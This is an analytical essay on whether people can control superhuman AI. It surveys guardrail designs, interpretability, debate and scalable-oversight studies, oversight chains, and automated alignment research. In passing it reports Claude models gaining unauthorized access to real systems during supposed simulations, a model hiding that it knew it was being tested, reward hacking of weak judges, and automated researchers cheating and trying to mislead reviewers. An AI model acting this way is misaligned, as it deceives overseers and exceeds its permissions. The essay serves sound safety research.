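Byrnes doubts that the most powerful systems will learn as today's language models do. He expects them to be more like a brain, which changes its connections as it thinks. Belrose and Pope say that developers can test a model thousands of times and wipe its memory after each trial. Byrnes replies that a system of his kind would be slightly different after reading the morning newspaper, so the old tests might no longer apply. Belrose denies that the argument depends on language models. Developers could include this kind of learning in their experiments, cut the system's reasoning short, or return it to an earlier state. These are advantages over dealing with a person, but restoring an earlier version of a system does not undo what it has already done.

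The claim that developers choose everything a model experiences also has limits in practice. Soares expects clever systems to find ways to tell a simulation from the real world. Choosing a model's surroundings also offers little protection if developers are mistaken about what those surroundings are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines misaligned conduct by Claude models that gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests they had been told were simulations.

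Finally, people may not use a solution even if it is easy. Byrnes expects that someone who hopes to make money, win a war, or just see what happens will build an AI strongly driven to achieve some result. He also expects some people to think it unethical to make only obedient machines. He therefore leans toward pessimism even assuming that control has a simple technical solution. Whether or not his pessimism is justified, the 1 percent estimate must account for both the technical difficulty and the chance that everyone who builds a dangerous system will bother to control it.

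### LeCun's objectives and guardrails

LeCun, who likened AI safety to the refinement of turbojets, has similar faith in engineering but no faith in language models. A chatbot produces an answer piece by piece from patterns it learned in training, and developers can make a bad answer unlikely but can't rule it out. The system LeCun proposed would instead predict the results of possible actions, score those results against objectives people had given it, and take the best action that stayed within a set of guardrails.

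A warehouse robot of this kind, told to fetch a box quickly, might discard every route that passed within a meter of a worker. It wouldn't need to care about the worker, because its planner would reject any route that broke the rule. The design is attractive because, if it worked, engineers could put a limit where the system chooses what to do, without guessing what aims training had produced.

Unlike distance, though, deception isn't easy to measure. A guardrail against misleading customers would need to recognize misleading statements, and engineers would probably have to train a model to do that. This would bring back the problem that what looks good can differ from what is good. A more capable planner would also be better at finding plans that the guardrail wrongly allows.

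Yudkowsky and Soares complain in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that the main elaboration of LeCun's idea is a presentation so short on specifics that it is hard to criticize. They add that companies can't make an AI care about guardrails, just as they can't make it care about a wonderful future for everyone. That second point applies better to a chatbot than to LeCun's planner, which would follow its guardrails whether or not it cared about them. But they are right that the presentation lacks specifics, and a reader can't judge whether the guardrails would hold without knowing how engineers would write the difficult ones.

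In 2023 LeCun said that companies would not give agency to language models, because the models were so hard to control and steer, and would never connect such systems to the internet and let them do whatever they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that doing so would be crazy, but observe that companies did it anyway. One early example was Truth Terminal, a language model that ran in an automatic loop and could post anything on Twitter. The agents that companies now sell are mostly language models with tools attached. Developers limit them through training, written instructions and outside filters. LeCun's planner would exclude forbidden actions by design, but nothing in the basic design of these agents does. His design may still work, since nobody has tried it at this level of ability, but it gives no reason for confidence in the agents people are using.

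### Reading what is inside

With language models, then, much depends on whether developers can tell what training has produced. They have all the weights, but Soares says there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them. Byrnes gives the example of a model that always outputs "apple" after a certain prompt. He says it might take decades to explain why it didn't output "banana", whereas if an airplane pitched left in thin air, its designers could probably explain the fault quite soon.

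Soares expects researchers to understand these systems eventually, but he thinks people will learn from the same research how to make AI much more capable before they learn how to align it. He also doubts that a first theory of machine thinking would hold for a superintelligence. Newton's mechanics passed every test for two centuries but still failed at very high energies. Physicists could learn from that failure, but people might not survive a similar one with AI.

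Pope answered that the argument about read-write access had almost nothing to do with understanding. Gradient descent works even if the people using it don't know how the system works inside. The one-weight model above is an example, since correcting it took only arithmetic. But developers who don't understand a system have to judge it by its behavior, and a deceptive system would behave well. They may still need to look inside it to find out whether the training worked.

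Interpretability researchers try to do this. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes how Anthropic's team has changed course. For years the team tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

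Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of the model's activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the snapshot from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which a developer relying on good behavior in tests would need to know.

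A close reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a human reader thinks, since training could lead the two copies to use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't directly reward honest or readable explanations, and checked their findings by other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it. Anthropic now builds monitors on such tools and runs them on models in use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defense.

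Developers increasingly need interpretability tools because they are losing an easier way to see what a model is doing, which is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Soares was therefore right that full understanding would lag behind capability. Lindsey's update doesn't show that he was right about why, since models may have improved for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

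Some researchers are more hopeful about a fuller account of how networks work. Goodfire, an interpretability company, recently argued that a network's individual units, its neurons, are easier to interpret than people had assumed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that Goodfire found a single identifiable role for most neurons. Goodfire could also remove 92 percent of neuron activations, starting with the weakest, and increase the model's error by only 2.9 percent. Although testingthewaters praises the work, they caution that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to those companies' unpublished designs. Knowing what a neuron does on ordinary text might also be little help in predicting what it does in situations new to the model.

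Goodfire also wants to use these tools during training. In *Intentional design*, it proposes controlling what a model learns from each example and warns that many such attempts fail because they work against the changes gradient descent would otherwise make. The warning applies to the most obvious use of a lie detector, lowering a model's score whenever the detector finds a lie. The model might become honest, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses, and either would raise its score. Developers could tell which had happened only by using another inspection method kept out of training.

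## Answers that use AI systems to oversee stronger ones

Developers who can't yet rely on tools for reading a model could have other AI systems check its work. Optimists can therefore answer that people would control a system smarter than themselves in stages and with AI help. People would first check a system slightly more capable than themselves. Once they had good reason to trust it, it would help them check the next, slightly more capable system, and so on up to superintelligence. Each overseer would face only a small capability gap, even if the gap between people and the last system were enormous.

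Suppose a bank wants to use a system that designs trading strategies the bank's staff can't understand. The staff can understand a weaker model's work, so they test that model for months on strategies whose flaws they already know. Then they have it review the stronger system's strategies and explain any problems in terms they can check. If the stronger system proves reliable, it reviews the work of its successor.

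At every step, the overseer must notice when the stronger system misbehaves, and people must then turn that system into one they can trust as an overseer. Ryan Greenblatt doubted the second part. Most experiments measure only how well the overseer judges, so even a perfect score would leave the second part untested.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one way for a weaker overseer to check a stronger system. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. A judge who could not find the faulty line in a long proof may recognize the fault when the opposing debater, which has an incentive to look for it, points it out. The method depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones, and on arguments being easier to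 check than to produce.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, where guessing would have scored 50. Accuracy didn't rise for people who heard from a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, which might be wrong, but that group had started ten points higher, which weakens the comparison. A weighted vote among several judges gave the best human result, 65.3 percent.

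AI systems would do much of the judging after the first step of a chain, and results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79 percent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. On panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs. The pattern reversed on more varied panels, which is a reason to avoid using a single model for the whole panel.

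*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why results vary so much. On coding and logic problems, debate helped a weak judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to verify. In two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less of its own checking after seeing a critique. A single critique gave most of the benefit. Developers could test for both conditions before relying on a debate, but they would need questions whose answers they already know.

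Two advisers can also cooperate, working through their disagreement step by step until they agree on an answer for the judge to check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method beat debate by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judge and did slightly worse than debate with two stronger judges. The result with the weakest judge is encouraging, since people would be the weakest judges of all. But neither adviser gains by exposing the other's mistakes, as an opponent in a debate would, so the method is riskier if both have the same blind spot or bad goal.

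### From a capability gap to a chance of success

None of these experiments shows how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out. (One of the colleagues is Max Tegmark.) They treated oversight as a game that the overseer wins by catching or stopping the other system, and they applied the standard formula for chess ratings, known as Elo ratings:

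chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the other system's rating at the game minus the overseer's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the other system is rated 400 points higher, the overseer wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for how well it played as overseer and another for how well it played against one. They then compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected extra ability to make no difference below some minimum, then to raise skill steadily, and finally to stop helping once a player was as good as the game allows, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Results from a simple counting game followed this pattern, so they went on to four games closer to real oversight.

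| Game | What the overseer has to do | Whom greater ability helps | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge, but hardly the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group, which player is secretly an enemy | Both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides, the other model more | 10.0% |
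| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The overseer, but hardly the other AI | 9.4% |

The last column uses a gap in general ability, and each figure assumes that people split that gap into the best number of steps. Success generally falls further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7 percent is by far the highest figure, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would win half the time. In the other games, a random player would almost never win.

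These figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap Engels and colleagues could have observed was 274 points. They got the results for 400 points by extending lines fitted to smaller gaps, and the trend may not continue that far. The more reliable finding is probably how much the games differ in which side they favor. If extra ability helps overseers more than it helps the systems they watch, oversight gets easier as both sides improve. Developers have some freedom to choose forms of oversight with this property.

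### When more steps help

A simplified example shows why splitting a gap can help. Suppose the target system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the oversight game for either side. Suppose the task also favors the overseer by 300 points, as it might if hiding a fault in a program were much harder than finding one. The overseer would then beat an equally able system about 85 percent of the time.

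If people cross the whole gap in one step, the other system's 400-point lead in ability exceeds the overseer's 300-point advantage at the task, and the overseer wins about 36 percent of the time. With two steps, each overseer faces a system only 200 points more able, so it has a net lead of 100 points and wins 64 percent of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is about 41 percent (0.64 × 0.64). The table gives the chances for longer chains and for a task that favors neither side.

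| Steps | Each step, 300-point advantage | Whole chain | Each step, no advantage | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 36% | 2% |

Adding steps makes each one easier but also adds another chance to fail. With the 300-point advantage, no step can be safer than 85 percent, because that is the overseer's chance of success against an equal. Beyond two steps, the extra chances to fail add more risk than the smaller gaps remove. Without the advantage, an overseer would lose to an equal half the time, and splitting the gap would only lower the overall chance of success.

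So a chain helps only when the task itself favors the overseer, and it becomes dependable only when that advantage is very large. On the same assumptions, a 99 percent chance of crossing the 400-point gap would require an advantage of about 1,120 points, enough for the overseer to beat an equally able opponent roughly 998 times in 1,000. An optimist who relies on a chain should therefore be able to name an oversight task that favors the overseer that much and explain how the advantage was measured.

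As with the survival stories, multiplying the chances assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If two steps each succeed 64 percent of the time, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 28 percent, if the failures never coincide, to 64 percent, if they always do. For four steps at 76 percent, the range is 4 to 76 percent. Shared flaws push the result toward the top of the range, but they also mean that later steps give little protection against a mistake in the method.

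The arithmetic also counts every step as either a success or a failure. An overseer might approve a slightly biased system, which would bring its bias to the next check even though every step so far had been recorded as a success. A reader raised a similar worry in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic. The reader argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models will tend to make the same ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either grow or shrink. They ran experiments only on single steps and calculated the results for chains.

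They also suggest measuring safety by the half-life of control, which is how long it takes for the chance that people are still in control to fall to one half. If a chain must succeed once a year and fails 1 percent of the time, the half-life is about 69 years. At a 10 percent failure rate, it is between six and seven years.

### Improvements since 2025

Optimists can fairly reply that these were early, untuned methods. Engels and colleagues used ordinary chatbots available in early 2025 and told them which role to play. Neither the overseers nor their opponents had been trained for their roles, so better training could help both sides.

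The best evidence for the optimists' reply comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, and held back the answer key to check the model's accuracy. With only the judge in place, the model learned to exploit it, as Sam Marks feared models would exploit human raters, and its scores kept rising while its answers got worse. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which earned points whenever the judge rejected the answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy through many more rounds of training.

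The critic also raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training with the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting the model reply to the critic made up for much of the loss. This is a good result for a chain of AI overseers, since developers may well use one generation of models to judge the next.

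But that result took some care to get. The critic soon won almost every exchange until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its replies. They think that exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. The limit keeps the game balanced but leaves a critic less room to explain a subtle error. Mathematics also suits debate training, because every problem has a definite answer. Leike, who is optimistic about alignment, writes that Anthropic made little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. Deciding whether a research plan is wise is a fuzzy task, and so is much of what an overseer of superintelligence would have to do.

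Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tried something different, a guarantee about how often things go wrong. Their agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score them all. An action that looks very different from the default to many overseers gets a large penalty, and the agent may take it only if it is useful enough to outweigh the penalty. A caution setting determines how heavily the penalty counts, and it changes after every action:

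new caution = old caution + step size × (harm − target rate)

Harm is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it didn't. With a target rate of 5 percent and a step size of 1, caution rises by 0.95 after a violation and falls by 0.05 after a harmless action, so nineteen harmless actions cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate won't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. In tests on software repairs, weaker overseers kept the violation rate of a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target.

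This comes closer to an assurance than anything else in this line of work, but it covers only harm somebody notices afterward. An unnoticed violation would count as a harmless action and make the system less cautious. The guarantee also permits violations at the target rate, which may be fine for bad code but makes the guarantee useless against a failure nobody could recover from.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Oversight methods therefore have to improve faster than monitoring gets harder, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

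### The people who make the first check

A chain of overseers starts with people, who tend to believe a system they know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. The participants could question a language model that had answered 75 percent of the items correctly when asked directly, and they knew it was usually but not always right. They answered 71 percent correctly, so they would have done better to accept every answer the model gave. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no clear benefit overall.

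In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about twenty minutes researching each one online. The half who also got the model's suggestions about what to look up scored 73 percent, and the other half scored 74. After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

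These results are less hopeful than those of Carro and colleagues' experiment, in which reading a debate improved people's judgment. One likely reason is that Carro's judges saw two copies of a model disagree and had no way to tell which answer the model preferred. Recchia's participants could find out or were told, and many accepted that answer. Hiding the model's preference may be an easy improvement where possible, but a person supervising an agent at work usually sees what the agent has chosen to do.

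*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes how this can go wrong even when the supervisor works hard. Thirty-six people oversaw AI agents writing code, some of it with defects that caused no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they often failed to run the one check that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others. A company that judged its overseers by their effort or confidence would therefore learn little about whether they were catching defects.

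The participants in these studies weren't specialist auditors, and Recchia and colleagues used models that are now old. Experts with months to work might do much better. But a company that plans to start its chain with experts could test them in a similar way, on systems with known faults, and publish how many of the faults they found.

### Teams of overseers

As the systems being overseen get stronger, several AI systems would probably share the work of overseeing them, with one checking code, another reading logs and a third reviewing the first two. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that good behavior in a single agent doesn't reliably carry over to a team of the same agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep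 the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so every program showed how the agents that built it weighed lives against money.

Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, was much worse at building programs to detect sepsis when it worked as a team of one manager and eight programmers than when it worked alone. The share of cases the team's programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the team was only 3 points worse. A developer couldn't have predicted either result by testing one agent, or predicted one result from the other.

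On the sepsis task, much of the trouble came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents, but for much less of the gap on the news task.

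Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. This is a problem for any plan that assumes more reviewers mean more safety. The most effective approach was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. This brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and close to it on the news task for every model but one. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams of other models, or mixed teams, might behave differently.

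The remedy takes little effort, and a developer could use it in a chain of overseers now. But every agent in the experiment, including the safety lead, was trying to do its job. In a chain built to catch systems with bad aims, people would first need good reason to trust the agent they put in charge, because it could change all the other agents' work.

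## Answers that hand the problem to AI researchers

A chain of overseers works only if people can make each new system trustworthy before it starts checking the next. Nobody yet knows how to do that for systems far smarter than people. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to build a system about as good at alignment research as human experts and run many copies of it, hoping the copies will work out how to align something smarter.

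### From superalignment to the automated researcher

OpenAI publicly adopted this plan in July 2023, when it announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI conceded that people wouldn't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so methods that depend on human supervision would not scale to superintelligence. It gave the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured and four years to solve the core technical problem.

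The team meant to train a roughly human-level alignment researcher and search it automatically for bad behavior and suspicious internals. They would then deliberately train misaligned models to test whether the whole procedure caught them. In a footnote, OpenAI added that solving the problem included convincing other researchers that it was solved.

OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after starting it, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike, who went to Anthropic, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to products. This is evidence about how a company keeps such promises under commercial pressure, but only weak evidence about whether the idea would work.

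OpenAI kept the idea of having AI do alignment research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says the full automated researcher it wants by March 2028 could also do alignment research. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the same plan but adds that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

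Anthropic is automating alignment research because, according to its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Google DeepMind's published approach to misalignment prioritizes other measures. It relies first on training, with AI helping people judge what a model does, and then on security measures around the model in case the training fails.

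### Checking and producing

The plan is based on the premise that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds. The check works whether or not the person who supplied the numbers is honest.

Leike makes the best case for applying this to alignment in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence directly, which might be extremely difficult. They only need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could read and understand its work, because it would be at their level in their own field. If human researchers could solve the problem eventually, the model could too, and thousands of copies might do it in months.

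Much of this was already happening when Leike wrote in January 2026. Claude was writing almost all of the research code and reading most of the transcripts that researchers check for misbehavior. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. In Anthropic's tests, simple changes to training had also nearly eliminated one kind of misbehavior, which Leike calls agentic misalignment.

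Leike concedes that all of this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written first for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) likewise calls most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

Models may also lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Leike proposes letting them try many ideas, then having them replicate the interesting findings many times. Replication would weed out results due to luck, but it would do less to catch a flaw in an experiment's design, because every replication would repeat it.

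### What automated researchers have done so far

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment on a small version of the superintelligence problem. A weak model teaches a stronger one, as people would have to teach a system smarter than themselves, and the question is how much of its own ability the stronger model can still show. The measure is:

performance gap recovered = (taught model's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best possible score − teacher's score)

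If the teacher scores 60 and the strong model could score 80, then a strong model that scores 75 after the teaching has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning the best existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The result only partly generalized. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and skip the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It could do so because people could still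 follow what the agents had done.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. But Leike (2026), one of the colleagues, wrote on X the same day that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. The team had therefore given the agents a problem whose solution would help with the rest of alignment research. Better ways of learning from a weak teacher would let agents work on questions where people can give only weak supervision.

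The next experiment came closer to the plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, and send it to a separate program for scoring. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

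The agents did better than 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the humans offered ideas. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. A weaker system did help align a stronger one, but the gap between them was tiny (156 against 158 on a general capability index), and people had chosen which failures to look for.

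The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight of those attempts, they tried to mislead the reviewer. None of this affected the reported methods. But the monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, and in the main experiment another Claude model conducted and judged the audits. If Claude models share a blind spot, the researcher, the monitor and the judge may all have had it.

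The study's other title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more accurate. In both experiments, people supplied the measure and the agents improved the score, so neither experiment automated the design of the measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and observes that designing the measures is often the hardest part.

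### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics shows how well the plan could work if the measure were perfect. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He had found the proof with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read it. The communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after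 several independent checks.

People could trust a proof they hadn't read because they already had an exact statement of what it had to prove. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a particular line. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal version of that statement. Mathematicians could check the statement and its definitions, which are short, for mistakes without reading the proof.

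They also had a checker they trusted. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the part of the program that applies those rules is small enough for experts to examine and for others to rewrite independently. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits this checking with letting researchers trust AI-generated mathematics. Even if a hostile machine had written all 17 million lines, the theorem would be just as secure unless the machine had found a bug in the checker.

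The proof is a precedent for people relying safely on AI work they haven't read. The same method would work for any question that people can state exactly and whose answer they can check mechanically, including some safety questions. For instance, AI systems could prove that the software isolating an agent from the internet has no flaw of a specified type.

"This system is safe" is hard to state precisely enough to prove. Ordinary software can enforce an exact rule, such as that the hospital's bill-paying agent never opens a patient's file. Proving that the agent never harms a patient would require a definition of harm, a description of the hospital, and an account of how a late payment to a supplier might leave a ward without oxygen. The proof would cover only the hospital as described, and would guarantee nothing wherever the real one differed.

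Describing the machine more exactly doesn't help much either. Developers have every number inside a model, but nobody can define deception in terms of those numbers. So researchers use substitutes such as benchmarks and audits, which catch the failures somebody thought to test for. OpenAI wants developers to write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

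### Research that nobody can grade

Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails because people can't tell sound alignment proposals from flawed or deceptive ones, so a machine that produces proposals leaves people no better off. Human debate gives their view some support. Soares and Quintin Pope could not agree on what Pope's argument about training was meant to show, even though Pope made it in a short essay in plain English and had no reason to deceive anyone.

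In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could end in catastrophe even if the AI researchers are not secretly working against people. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of these, because developers can't put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so somebody has to judge how well test results apply to situations nobody has tested.

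Human researchers face the same difficulty, but training could make it worse for AI. Rewarding research that reviewers approve of would leave in place the errors they miss, a problem like the one Sam Marks worried about with human raters. AI systems may also make mistakes no human would think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a secret test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test to the model taking it.

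Combining sound papers can also lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new system is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that an honest system was certain to produce and a scheming one had an even chance of producing. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a thousand. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, and so would all have come out the same way, they count as a single paper, and the chance is one in three. An AI workforce that shares its training is likely to share assumptions, perhaps without anyone knowing which ones.

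In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but in alignment research a developer might not discover one until it had relied on the flawed research and released a misaligned system.

### Whether the plan postpones the answer

Other critics call the plan alignment bootstrapping and say it postpones the question. The developer says that a slightly weaker system will work out how people can control a superintelligence, but when asked how people will know they can trust that weaker system, refers to the one before it. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people must already know that the first system isn't scheming, and the plan gives them no way to find out.

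Pachocki's essay shows how hard this circularity is to avoid. Developers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. But they need such a theory, or a good substitute, to know whether that AI has the aims they tried to give it.

Leike would reply that the first automated researchers don't need much trust, because they aren't yet dangerous and people can give them research in small pieces and check each one. An agent can write the code for an experiment, rerun someone else's, or search for a training method that lowers a score, and a person can verify the result. The two Anthropic experiments show that this works when the task is well defined. Postponing the harder problem can also be reasonable if each step prepares people for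 the next, as when parents teach a child to cross a quiet street long before she has to cope with a motorway. Research done this way might also produce clear evidence that a system is dangerous, which would be useful even if nobody found a way to fix it.

However, the pieces don't stay small or crisp. A commenter on Leike's essay pointed out that technical work requires judgment throughout, in choices such as what to plot and which odd pattern to mention, so nobody can take the fuzzy parts out and check them separately. Someone must also decide what the pieces show together. People do that now, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of it as research grows in volume and moves beyond what people can follow.

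The systems also have to be capable enough to make progress where human researchers haven't, yet limited enough for people to understand and contain. The range of ability that meets both conditions may be wide or almost nonexistent. Developers may not stay in that range for long, because the same agents also speed up work on capabilities, where an experiment gives a clear score within hours. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly because the worst failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. Pachocki also acknowledges that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

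### When "AI will find it" would count as a mechanism

By itself, the answer "AI will find a way to align superintelligence" describes a way of looking for a mechanism without giving one. A doctor in 1950 could have said something similar about polio, that researchers would find a vaccine, without knowing what would be in it. That would have been reasonable because everybody knew how to tell whether a vaccine worked. You vaccinate some children and not others, and count the cases. There is no such trial for aligning superintelligence, since the equivalent of counting cases is releasing the system.

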